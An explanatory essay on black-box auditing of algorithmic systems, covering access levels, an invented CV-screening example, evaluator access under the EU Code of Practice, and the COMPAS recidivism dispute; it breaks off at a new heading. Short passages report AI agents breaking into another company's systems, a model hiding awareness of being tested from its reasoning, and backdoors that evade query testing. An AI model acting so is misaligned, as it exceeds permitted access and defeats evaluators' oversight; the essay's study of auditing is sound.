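# Access levels in black-box investigation of algorithmic systems: what API queries, user-side testing and documentation can each show

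## What a black-box investigation is

A black-box investigation uses an algorithmic system's inputs and outputs to find out how it behaves, without seeing its inner workings. The system might score loan applicants, rank search results, choose the posts in a social media feed or answer questions. Its owner usually keeps the code and data private, so outsiders who want to know whether it discriminates, or does what the owner advertises, have to work with whatever access they can get. Much of the literature calls this auditing. The broader term "investigator" covers regulators, hired auditors, academics, journalists and the evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities.

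An invented example is a CV-screening tool that a vendor sells to large employers. The tool's model takes a CV and a job advert and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. The employer sets a cut-off and invites the applicants who score above it. Outsiders might have four kinds of access to this tool. The vendor sells access to an API (application programming interface), which lets software submit a CV and receive the score. Applicants upload their CV and fill in a form on a web portal, and days later they receive an invitation or a rejection, but no score. The employer keeps a file of past decisions, with one row per applicant. The vendor has also published a description of the tool's training data, its intended use and the results of some in-house tests.

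Real employers have reasons to keep such files and publish such documents. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. As Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules require the auditor to use records of the tool's actual use, and allow made-up test data only where there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

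### The system as a function

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, treat the system under test as a function. It has a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs; the investigator submits an input, as any user would, and records what comes back. For most products that people actually use, two more things belong inside the brackets:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *s*, *ε*)

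Here *x* is the input, *s* is whatever the system has stored about the user, *ε* is chance, and *y* is the output.

Through the API or the portal, an investigator can set the input *x* to anything the interface accepts. An investigator who has only the file of past decisions can't change *x*, because the file covers only the people who actually applied, and can see only the parts of *x* that the employer saved.

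Stored context is harder to obtain. For the CV tool, it might include a person's earlier applications or the age of their account. A video site keeps a viewing history, and a chat product may keep notes on past conversations. An investigator can set part of *s* by opening a new account and controlling all its activity, but seldom sees what the system has stored. Investigators can neither set nor see chance. Language models usually pick each word partly by a random draw, and companies run experiments in which different users get different versions of a product. About all an investigator can do is send the same input many times and see how the answers vary.

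Investigators can see the output, but only in the form a given interface provides. The same judgment on a CV appears as 0.62 in the API and as a polite rejection in the portal.

The owner can also change *f* itself at any time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. So when two nearly identical CVs get different answers, the difference between the CVs is only one possible explanation. The accounts may have had different histories, the random draw may have differed, or the vendor may have updated the system between the two queries.

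### The model and the deployed system

The model is the trained component that turns an input into a score, a decision or text. The deployed system is the whole product people encounter, including the model and its instructions, filters, tools, stored user data and interface. The distinction matters because investigators often test a model and then draw conclusions about a product.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the web, desktop and mobile apps for its model Claude put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, at the start of every conversation. Anthropic updates these instructions from time to time, and the updates do not apply to the API. The same question can therefore reach the same model with different text in front of it, depending on whether it is typed into the app or sent through the API. Copying the app's instructions into an API query would only partly remove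 this difference, because for current models Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

A chat product may also run filters that block a request before it reaches the model or withhold a reply afterwards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot examine those filters separately from the rest of the system. A refusal might come from the model's training, the standing instructions or a filter, and can look the same on the screen in each case. Similarly, a rejection in the CV tool's portal might reflect a low score, a high cut-off, or a form answer about work permits that ended the application before the model scored anything.

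### Kinds of access

Four terms recur in the field, defined here much as Casper and colleagues define them. Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the system's inner workings. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to a possible next piece of text). White-box access is full access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training), activations and gradients, with the ability to retrain it. Documentation access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, is access to information about how the system was built, tested and deployed. It can range from a one-page public summary to the full training records.

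Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. They compare access to a model's weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. Documentation would be the engineers' file on the car, which an investigator may have without ever seeing the car itself.

Published classifications of access differ in detail, particularly in how they use "grey-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for the access of a firm that runs somebody else's model and has the logs and instructions of its own product, but nothing from inside the model.

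### Who investigates

In-house investigators work for the system's owner. Hired investigators work under a contract with the owner, which usually specifies what they may examine. A recent variant is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. Official investigators act for a public authority. Uninvited investigators, mostly academics, journalists and civil society groups, have neither a contract nor legal powers.

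The literature has no settled names for different kinds of auditors. Cen and Alur use "external" for an auditor the company has hired. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, would call the same auditor "internal", because they have a contract with the company, and keep "external" for auditors the company did not invite.

Uninvited investigators usually have the least access, mainly because nobody is obliged to give them any. Companies want to protect trade secrets and their users' data, and some statutes support this. California's consumer privacy act, for example, does not oblige a business to divulge trade secrets in the risk assessments it must file. Cen and Alur note that outside investigators sometimes do not tell the company about the test, so they cannot ask for its cooperation. Outside investigators also lack legal protection, and Birhane and colleagues describe them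 as vulnerable to corporate retaliation once the results are out. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments in AI still rely on public information and publicly available products. Yet uninvited investigators also have the fewest conflicts of interest. A company's own staff can examine nearly everything, but outsiders have good reason to doubt what they report.

Official status does not guarantee an investigator access to a system's internals. In a scenario described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can check whether poisoned training data caused this, and the advisory firm can examine its own logs. The regulator, investigating afterward, has only inputs and outputs unless the model's maker cooperates, and reaches a conclusion with much lower confidence.

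An invitation from the company does not guarantee more than black-box access. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the terms limited the investigators to seven questions agreed in advance and let OpenAI redact anything non-public from their report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the basic black-box access that any customer has to a released one.

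### From paired testers to algorithm audits

The method comes from research on discrimination by people. In the spring of 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sent about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, to shop for homes advertised in newspapers across 40 metropolitan areas. The testers in each pair had similar circumstances and asked about the same housing, so a consistent difference in treatment would point to race. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) presented the results as definitive evidence of discrimination in both sales and rentals. Paired testing was already in use, but this was the first national audit to use it.

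Researchers on hiring moved the test onto paper. They write equivalent CVs, put "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, assign the names at random and count the employers' replies. Paper has an advantage here, since two human testers always differ in more than race, while two CVs can be identical except for the name. (The control is still imperfect: a name can signal social class as well as race.)

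*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. It opens with the case of SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched with IBM in 1960. The system came to list American's own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Travel agents and competitors noticed this from the search results alone. When Congress asked about it, the airline's president said that favouring its own flights was why it had built the system. In 1984, regulators required that the ranking criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked.

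Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure of this sort would be enough for modern platforms. A large ranking system's code contains no explicit instruction to discriminate, and its behavior depends on the data it processes, so investigators have to give it inputs and examine the results. They sketched five designs: reading the code, collecting what ordinary users saw, sending automated queries, running fake user accounts (sock puppets), and recruiting real people as testers. They preferred recruiting testers, largely because automated access seemed likely to break platforms' terms of service and perhaps the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

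Moving from landlords to platforms also changed what the test measures. The housing audits put a few questions to each of many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, whereas an algorithm audit puts many questions to one system to draw conclusions about that system and the company behind it. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected organised corporate opposition, "particularly so from the guilty".

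### Four questions

Someone who asks whether a CV-screening tool is biased may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

Investigators can measure how often something happens, such as the share of women and the share of men that a tool passes. Any such rate depends on the inputs tested. Le Merrer and colleagues cite a study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which found them 8.1% to 20.6% worse on female faces than on male ones. The researchers had deliberately balanced their set of faces by gender and skin type. This allows a fair comparison between groups, but the error rate among the products' real customers could be higher or lower, depending on whose photographs they submit.

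Someone else may want to know whether something can happen at all, and one instance is enough to show that it can. Le Merrer and colleagues imagine a flight search site that says it ranks flights by price. A single search that lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one refutes that claim, but it doesn't show whether this happens in half of all searches or one in a million.

To find out what causes an outcome, investigators need enough control over the inputs to change one, hold the rest fixed, and repeat the test often enough to average out chance. Such a test can show that an input affects the outcome without showing why. In 2013 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names that people associate with a racial group, and found that ads suggesting an arrest record were far more likely to appear beside Black-sounding names. The name affected the ad, but as Stanford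 HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) observes, this does not explain why. Google might have targeted those names deliberately, or the system might have picked up a pattern in what earlier users searched for and clicked on. These explanations would call for rather different remedies, but this kind of input-output testing does not show which is correct.

The hardest of the four to establish is whether something never happens. If the CV tool's vendor promises that an applicant's age never affects the score, one pair of CVs that differ only in age but reliably get different scores would disprove it. Proving the promise true from outside would mean testing every possible CV, and there are far too many. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a system that takes small colour images, each made up of 150,528 numbers, when the tester can make only a few hundred queries.

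A clean run of tests gives a statistical bound on how common a fault is. If the fault affects a share *p* of the inputs that the investigator draws from, and the draws are independent, the chance that *N* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 300 tests, the chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of CVs is about 5%, so a clean result is decent evidence against a fault that common. The chance of missing a fault that affects one CV in 10,000 is about 97%.

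## What an access level permits

The bound from 300 clean tests holds only if the investigator can draw CVs at random from the right pool, submit 300 of them, and get every answer from the same version of the tool. Someone with the vendor's API can probably do this, but an applicant with one portal account can't, and neither can a researcher with only the file of past decisions. Whether a method works depends on specific things the investigator can do, and a phrase like "black-box access" leaves most of them unstated.

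### Nine operations

An access level can usefully be defined as a set of permitted operations. Nine operations matter for most investigations: choosing the inputs, seeing the outputs, repeating a query, changing one feature at a time, setting the user context, seeing scores, knowing the version, switching filters off and staying unidentified.

Most of these permissions correspond to a part of the formula *y* = *f*(*x*, *s*, *ε*). Choosing inputs controls *x*, setting the user context controls some of *s*, and repeating a query averages out *ε*. Seeing scores means receiving *y* as a number, before a cut-off turns it into yes or no. Knowing the version means knowing which *f* produced the answer, and switching filters off changes *f* by removing one of its components. Staying unidentified, which isn't part of the formula, keeps the owner from distinguishing an investigator's queries from a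 customer's and treating them differently.

The four kinds of access to the CV tool compare roughly as follows. These are typical terms, and a vendor could offer more or less access.

| Operation | API | User-side | Past records | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the inputs | Yes | Yes, within what the form accepts | No | No |
| See the outputs | Yes, from the model | Yes, from the whole product | Yes, if saved | Only in summary |
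| Repeat a query | Yes, thousands of times | Slowly, with new accounts | No | No |
| Change one feature at a time | Yes | Yes, if the accounts match | No | No |
| Set the user context | Only if the API accepts it as input | Partly, by building up accounts | No | No |
| See scores | Usually | Seldom | If saved | Averages at most |
| Know the version | Often | Seldom | If saved | Yes, for the version described |
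| Switch filters off | Only by special agreement | No | No | No |
| Stay unidentified | Seldom, since the vendor issues a key | Often, with care | No, but the decisions came first | Yes, if public |

Repeating a query takes a few lines of code through the API but is harder on the portal. An applicant who uploads the same CV twice has an earlier application on record the second time, so *s* has changed and the second upload does not exactly repeat the first query. Fresh accounts avoid this, but each needs its own email address and perhaps a phone number, so a small team may manage only a few dozen.

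With the file of past decisions, an investigator can compare men and women whose saved details match. These applicants may still differ in something the employer didn't save, such as the wording of their CVs, which the model used but the investigator can't read. One advantage of the file is that the tool made those decisions before the investigation began, so nobody could have adjusted its behaviour because of the investigation. But the employer knows who has asked for the file and could leave rows out.

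A yes in the table also doesn't show how many queries an investigator can send. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that query limits on a commercial model can stop evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. An investigator limited to 50 queries a day is allowed to repeat a query, but would need six days to run the 300 tests.

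### The published classifications

Researchers have proposed several classifications of access, and they don't all classify the same thing. In early work on how reporters might investigate algorithms, the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos separated black boxes whose inputs and outputs are both observable from those whose outputs alone are observable. This distinction is a good starting point for any system, but it doesn't cover whether an investigator can choose the inputs. The employer's file, for example, shows the CV tool's inputs and outputs, but an investigator can't use it to run the experiments that the API allows.

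Other authors list methods, as Sandvig and colleagues did with their five designs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), written mainly for the UK regulator Ofcom, lists six methods: code audits, user surveys, scraping audits (a program collects what a website displays), API audits, sock-puppet audits and crowd-sourced audits (real users record what a platform shows them). The API audit is the new entry, and would have come under automated queries in the older list.

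Methods are a poor basis for defining access levels because they overlap. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes*, which uses four categories, notes that scraping and crowd-sourced audits can be hard to tell apart, and that the difference sometimes depends on whether users consented to the data collection. Two investigators who both run sock puppet accounts may also have quite different access if one of them knows which version of the feed each account received.

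Casper and colleagues work out which techniques an auditor can use at each level of access to a system's internals. With black-box access, they find, an auditor can run test sets, write attacks by hand, use a program to search for harmful inputs based only on the system's replies, or find an input that breaks another model and try it on this one. Grey-box access that includes probabilities also allows attacks that use them to guide the search.

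The remaining techniques for probing the model itself need much deeper access. They include attacks that use gradients (which measure how a small change would alter the model's output), attacks that tamper with the model's activations, the study of its internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the auditor chooses. All of them are possible with white-box access, and also with what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. Copying is the only difference between the two in their table of techniques, so a company worried about theft of its model can refuse it in negotiations and still permit every listed test.

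Charnock and colleagues address the narrower problem of testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. They treat model access, information about the model and time as separate dimensions, since an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. They combine these into access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
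|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one trained without refusals; visible reasoning text; filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities and filter responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
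| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and direct access to filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

"Minimal" information includes such things as the system prompt, while "comprehensive" extends to full reports of the company's own tests.

AL1 counts as black-box access under this scheme, but it allows much more than an ordinary paid API. Customers usually can't turn off a company's filters or query a version that never refuses. In an audit report, the term "black-box" alone could refer to either kind of access.

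The access levels differ less in the time they give evaluators than their descriptions suggest. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests, yet they list the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2. Recent practice has fallen short of that minimum. In 2025, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

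Keeping the dimensions separate makes the trade-offs easier to see. Log-probabilities reduce the number of answers an evaluator needs, which partly makes up for a short testing period. Long internal reports are of little use to someone who has three days to read them. But more access on one dimension can't always compensate for less on another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Queries alone may well fail to find it, even if the evaluator has the full training data and the specification of how the model should behave.

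### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code, and AEF-1

The three levels are partly an attempt to specify what "appropriate" means in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way for model providers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with outside testing, applies only to the most advanced models. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go further.

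Charnock and colleagues match each of these three standards to one of their access levels. AL1 is best practice, because companies already tend to let evaluators query models before release. AL2 is the state of the art, because some companies have sometimes granted the extra access it requires. AL3 is "more innovative", because as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

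The match gives negotiators something concrete to argue about, but it is fairly loose. The Code's three standards compare a practice with what the rest of the industry does at the time. If every provider began offering log-probabilities next year, they would move from the state of the art to best practice, even though evaluators could do no more with them than before. Some of the evidence for the current placement is also old. Charnock and colleagues' examples of companies granting access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities date from 2023. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that neither the AI Act nor the Code settles what makes a safety practice state of the art.

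The Code's clause on access provides for "adequate access" for evaluation teams. It lists activations, gradients, raw model outputs, reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards, all "as appropriate", without ranking them. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, some of these items belong to AL1 and others to AL3. According to the Code's opening recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Under Charnock and colleagues' matching of access levels to such standards, AL1 would then often be insufficient. They warn that best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough for compliance.

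Providers that sign the Code commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. This access covers the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than one already assessed are exempt. Providers can grant access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the model's parameters.

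The European Commission has stronger powers when it evaluates a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access through an API, to source code, to weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can set minimum speeds for the interface, which addresses rate limits, and have the provider turn off any logging of the Commission's queries. These powers are close to a list of operations, and the regulation ties the choice among them to the evaluation's objectives.

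The AEF-1 standard, from the AI Evaluator Forum, takes a similar approach. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* notice describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. It recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, system prompts, training information, internal test results and details of known weaknesses, and that they be able to fine-tune a model if customers can. Charnock and colleagues criticise both AEF-1 and the Code for not explaining concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

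### Why access levels don't form a ladder

AL1 to AL3 form a ladder because Charnock and colleagues defined each level to include everything in the one below. Sets of operations aren't generally nested this way. One access level is at least as strong as another if it includes every operation the other includes. If each has an operation the other lacks, neither is stronger. This is called a partial order. Nine operations make 512 possible sets, some of them nonsensical, and a ladder can include at most ten.

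Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 pairs of CVs through the CV tool's API, identical except for the name, and finds that those with the name "Lakisha" score 0.04 lower on average than those with "Emily". That is good evidence that the name affects the score. But the employer sets the cut-off, and the API user doesn't know whether it is 0.4 or 0.6, so can't say how many real applicants would lose an interview. An investigator with accounts on the tool's portal sees actual rejections, including those that come from the form and never involve the model. But a gap of 0.04 changes the outcome only when the two CVs fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so an investigator with a few dozen accounts could easily miss it.

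Cen and Alur compare black-box access to the way most people use Google Search or ChatGPT. The comparison is fair when distinguishing black-box access from inspecting a system's internals, but not when the question is about the product, since someone who queries a model through an API may get no stored history, a different system prompt and different filters.

Casper and colleagues' table has the same structure, although people often read its categories as steps from black-box to white-box access. Documentation access permits four kinds of work that no other category does, such as evaluating the training data or using the source code, but it permits none of the tests that involve running the model.

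Even white-box access doesn't include everything that other access levels can show. An investigator who has the CV model's weights can run it on any CV and study every activation, but the weights don't contain the employer's cut-off, the form's questions about work permits, or an applicant's earlier applications.

An investigator also can't easily get access to all nine operations through one channel. An evaluator who wants a filter switched off usually needs someone at the company to arrange it, which reveals to the company who is testing. The Commission's power to stop logging prevents the provider from studying the questions and preparing good answers, but the provider still knows that the Commission is testing and could, in principle, connect it to a better-behaved version. The Code's ban on storing or analysing evaluators' queries without permission has the same limit. Only an investigator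 whom the provider can't recognise is protected against special treatment, and that investigator has only the access that ordinary users get.

Ladders of access levels still have advantages. If the question concerns only the model, and each step keeps everything from the step before, more access is better. Three named levels are also much easier to write into a contract than a list of operations. But a reader may wrongly take "grey-box" to mean that the investigator could do everything an ordinary user could do and more. Casper and colleagues conclude that properly interpreting an audit's results requires knowing the access and methods behind them. A list of operations gives the reader that information directly. It also shows what a second channel would add, since an investigator with both the API and a set of portal accounts can perform every operation that either one permits.

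### Hard cases

Log-probabilities count as grey-box access in the schemes of both Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues, because they are information from inside the model. The CV tool's score of 0.62 is also a number the model computes, yet most people would call it an output. In practice, an investigator sees a score in both cases, and the difference is mainly in what the owner chose to sell.

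Access to log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a language model answers "yes" rather than "no" to a particular CV. If 1,000 repeated queries give "yes" 2% of the time, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. If the interface returns the log-probability of "yes", one query is enough, provided the product draws its answers directly from the model's probabilities. A value of −3.9 corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The gain is smaller with longer answers, because many wordings can mean "yes" and each has its own probability.

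Many language models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and some providers hide these from customers. Charnock and colleagues classify access to this text as black-box access, which seems right because the model generates it in the same way as the answer. The text can help an evaluator tell a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it, but it doesn't show everything that influences the answer. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may be aware of being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning, and argues that external evaluators need white-box access to deal with the problem.

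Access to a version of the model without refusals, which developers call "helpful-only", changes the system under test but gives the investigator no view of its internals. Results from this version show what the model could do for someone who got past its refusal training, but they are weak evidence of how often the released product would help that person.

The helpful-only version is most informative when the evaluator can also switch the filters off. Suppose the released product refuses a request. If it answers with the filters off, the filters were blocking the answer. If the helpful-only version answers with the filters still on, refusal training was responsible. If the evaluator gets an answer only by removing both safeguards, either one would have been enough to block it. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 therefore removes much of the difficulty with filters that Casper and colleagues found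 in black-box access. Charnock and colleagues also call AL1 black-box, so the two papers use the term for different sets of operations.

The papers differ more openly on fine-tuning through an API. A customer uploads training examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then queries the altered copy without seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning beyond ordinary grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and reserve the white-box category for evaluators who can also set the mathematical objective of the training. They disagree because the black, grey and white categories are based on how much an investigator can see, while fine-tuning changes the system. It belongs on the list as a tenth operation. An evaluator can use it to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but the findings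 describe the altered copy. They apply most directly to the product when customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

The last case is a research API that returns stored posts. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's example of an API audit, the investigator sends a search term and receives the number of matching posts. As with the CV tool's API, the investigator chooses an input and gets an output, but here the input goes to a database and the ranking algorithm that decides who sees which post never runs. Such an API can show how many posts on a platform repeat a false claim about vaccines, but not whether the platform's feed promotes them.

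For the purposes of the operations table, this is searchable access to past records. The test for black-box access is whether the system computes a new decision in response to the query. By that test, much published work had less than black-box access. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that in most of the research it surveyed, the auditors could not run the algorithm directly. It also suggests that a regulator with information-gathering powers could require a platform to build a custom API. If that API accepted an account's history and a set of candidate posts, and returned the posts in the order the feed would show them, investigators could experiment on the ranking itself.

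## Records of past outputs, without control of the inputs

An investigator who has only a file of past decisions can observe a system but can't intervene in it by changing one thing about an input and keeping the rest fixed. They can only compare the people in the file, who may differ in many ways at once. Records are good evidence of how a system treated the people it processed, but much weaker evidence of why, or of what it would do with someone new.

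Suppose the employer with the CV-screening tool provides a file of 200 decisions, 100 on men and 100 on women. The employer invited 60 of the men and 30 of the women, so the demographic parity gap (the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable outcome) is 30 percentage points. If the file is complete, this is the exact gap for these 200 people, and a statistical test is needed only to predict the gap among future applicants. If the 200 are like a random sample of those applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 43 points.

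### Two rules, one set of results

At least two different rules could have produced those numbers. Suppose that 60 of the men but only 30 of the women have two years' experience, because the employer advertised at a women's college and attracted many new graduates. An experience rule invites everyone with two years' experience and nobody else. A sex-based rule ignores experience and uses a skills test marked from 1 to 10, on which ten men and ten women got each mark. It invites men who scored 5 or more, but women only if they scored 8 or more.

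If test marks are unrelated to experience, the two rules give these results:

| Applicants | Invited under the experience rule | Invited under the sex-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 men with experience | 60 | 36 |
| 40 men without | 0 | 24 |
| 30 women with experience | 30 | 9 |
| 70 women without | 0 | 21 |
| All 100 men | 60 | 60 |
| All 100 women | 30 | 30 |

Hiding applicants' sex from the tool would close the gap under the sex-based rule and change nothing under the experience rule. But if the employer saved only each applicant's sex and the decision, the investigator sees just the bottom two rows and can't tell which rule the tool uses, even with two million decisions in the same proportions.

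If the experience rule is the real one, experience is a confounder: it differs between the groups and also affects the decision, so its effect looks like an effect of sex. Once the file includes experience, the investigator can tell the two rules apart by comparing men and women with the same amount of it. But there may always be another confounder that nobody recorded. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many causal models could have generated the same data, so the data alone seldom identify the right one. Investigators also need experiments, expert knowledge or explicit assumptions. One such experiment would be to send the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in sex, but this investigator can't send it anything.

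Adjusting for a feature can also hide discrimination. If the tool rejected people with career breaks, and women had more breaks because they had raised children, a comparison of men and women with equal breaks might show no gap. Whether that result means the tool is fair depends on whether a career break is a fair reason to reject someone, which isn't a statistical question.

Even a file that records every input does not show what the tool would do in cases that never arose. If the experience rule also rejected anyone over 60, but nobody over 60 had applied, the file would be identical with or without that clause.

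### Outcomes that nobody observed

An investigator needs to know people's outcomes to find out whether a tool makes mistakes, but the tool's own decisions determine whose outcomes can be seen. An employer, for example, learns how well an applicant does the job only if it hires them. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose the employer hires all 90 people it invited, and a year later 42 of the 60 men and 24 of the 30 women are doing well. The women's higher success rate, 80% against 70%, may mean that they had to meet a higher standard to be invited. But the file doesn't show how the 70 rejected women would have done, so the share of capable women the tool turned away could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 70 would have done well, to about 74% (70 of 94), if all of them would have. An investigator could assume that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones, but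 the tool presumably rejected them because they differed in some way.

### COMPAS

The past records that researchers have disputed most come from COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the news organisation's investigation, published in 2016, of the tool's use in Broward County, Florida. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.

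Scores alone would have shown only that Black defendants tended to score higher, so ProPublica also looked at outcomes. It matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The first three rows below are its results, and the last is calculated from its counts.

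| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share who reoffended overall | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool's errors fell unfairly on Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* on the basis of "predictive parity", meaning that a medium or high score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending for both groups (third row).

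Both sides could be right about their own rows, because arithmetic ties the rows together. If *F*, *m*, *v* and *p* are the four rows from top to bottom, then for each group

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their *F* must also differ. This dispute was about what counts as fair, so more records would not have settled it.

The outcomes also have weaknesses. They record arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, that bias affects both the scores and the outcomes used to check them. The outcomes also have a partial selective-labels problem, because the county used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial, and people in jail have little opportunity to reoffend. In one analysis, ProPublica left people out of the count while they were in jail. This corrects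 for the lost time, but not for any differences between the people judges detained and those they released.

None of the four rows shows whether race itself affected the score. The rejoinder *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased. ProPublica also ran a regression on 6,172 defendants. After adjusting for factors including age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, it found Black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Such a regression can substitute for an intervention only if it includes every relevant factor in the right form.

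Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica had the wrong functional form for age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave a formula in which the raw score, the number behind the 1-to-10 rating, falls in a straight line as age rises. Rudin and colleagues looked for people with no criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so plotting their scores against age should isolate its contribution. The plot showed a decline that slowed with age instead of following a straight line: the score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

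ProPublica had sorted defendants into only three age bands, with everyone from 25 to 45 in the middle one. Age alone accounts for a difference of about 0.76 points on the raw scale between a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old, according to the reconstructed curve. Race and age are correlated in the data, so some of the effect of age could have shown up as an effect of race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 in their best-performing model. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

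I think this does more to undermine ProPublica's regression than to show that race has no effect.

Models with and without race fitted the scores almost equally well, much as the two hiring rules fitted the same file. Rudin and colleagues also lacked the answers to 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which feed into the score and may be related to race. They acknowledged that only the tool's designers could check their hypotheses.

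Northpointe's reply supplied some of what the records lacked. The company called the formula in its guide an informal description and pointed out that the software counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they report finding a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score after switching to arrests. A full explanation would still need the missing answers and the exact calculation. Northpointe had given ProPublica the basics of its formula in 2016 but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

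Outsiders could at least check each other's work, because ProPublica had published its data and code. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) examined the same files and reported an important problem in the two-year datasets, so the percentages in the table are best read as approximate.

### The health-care algorithm

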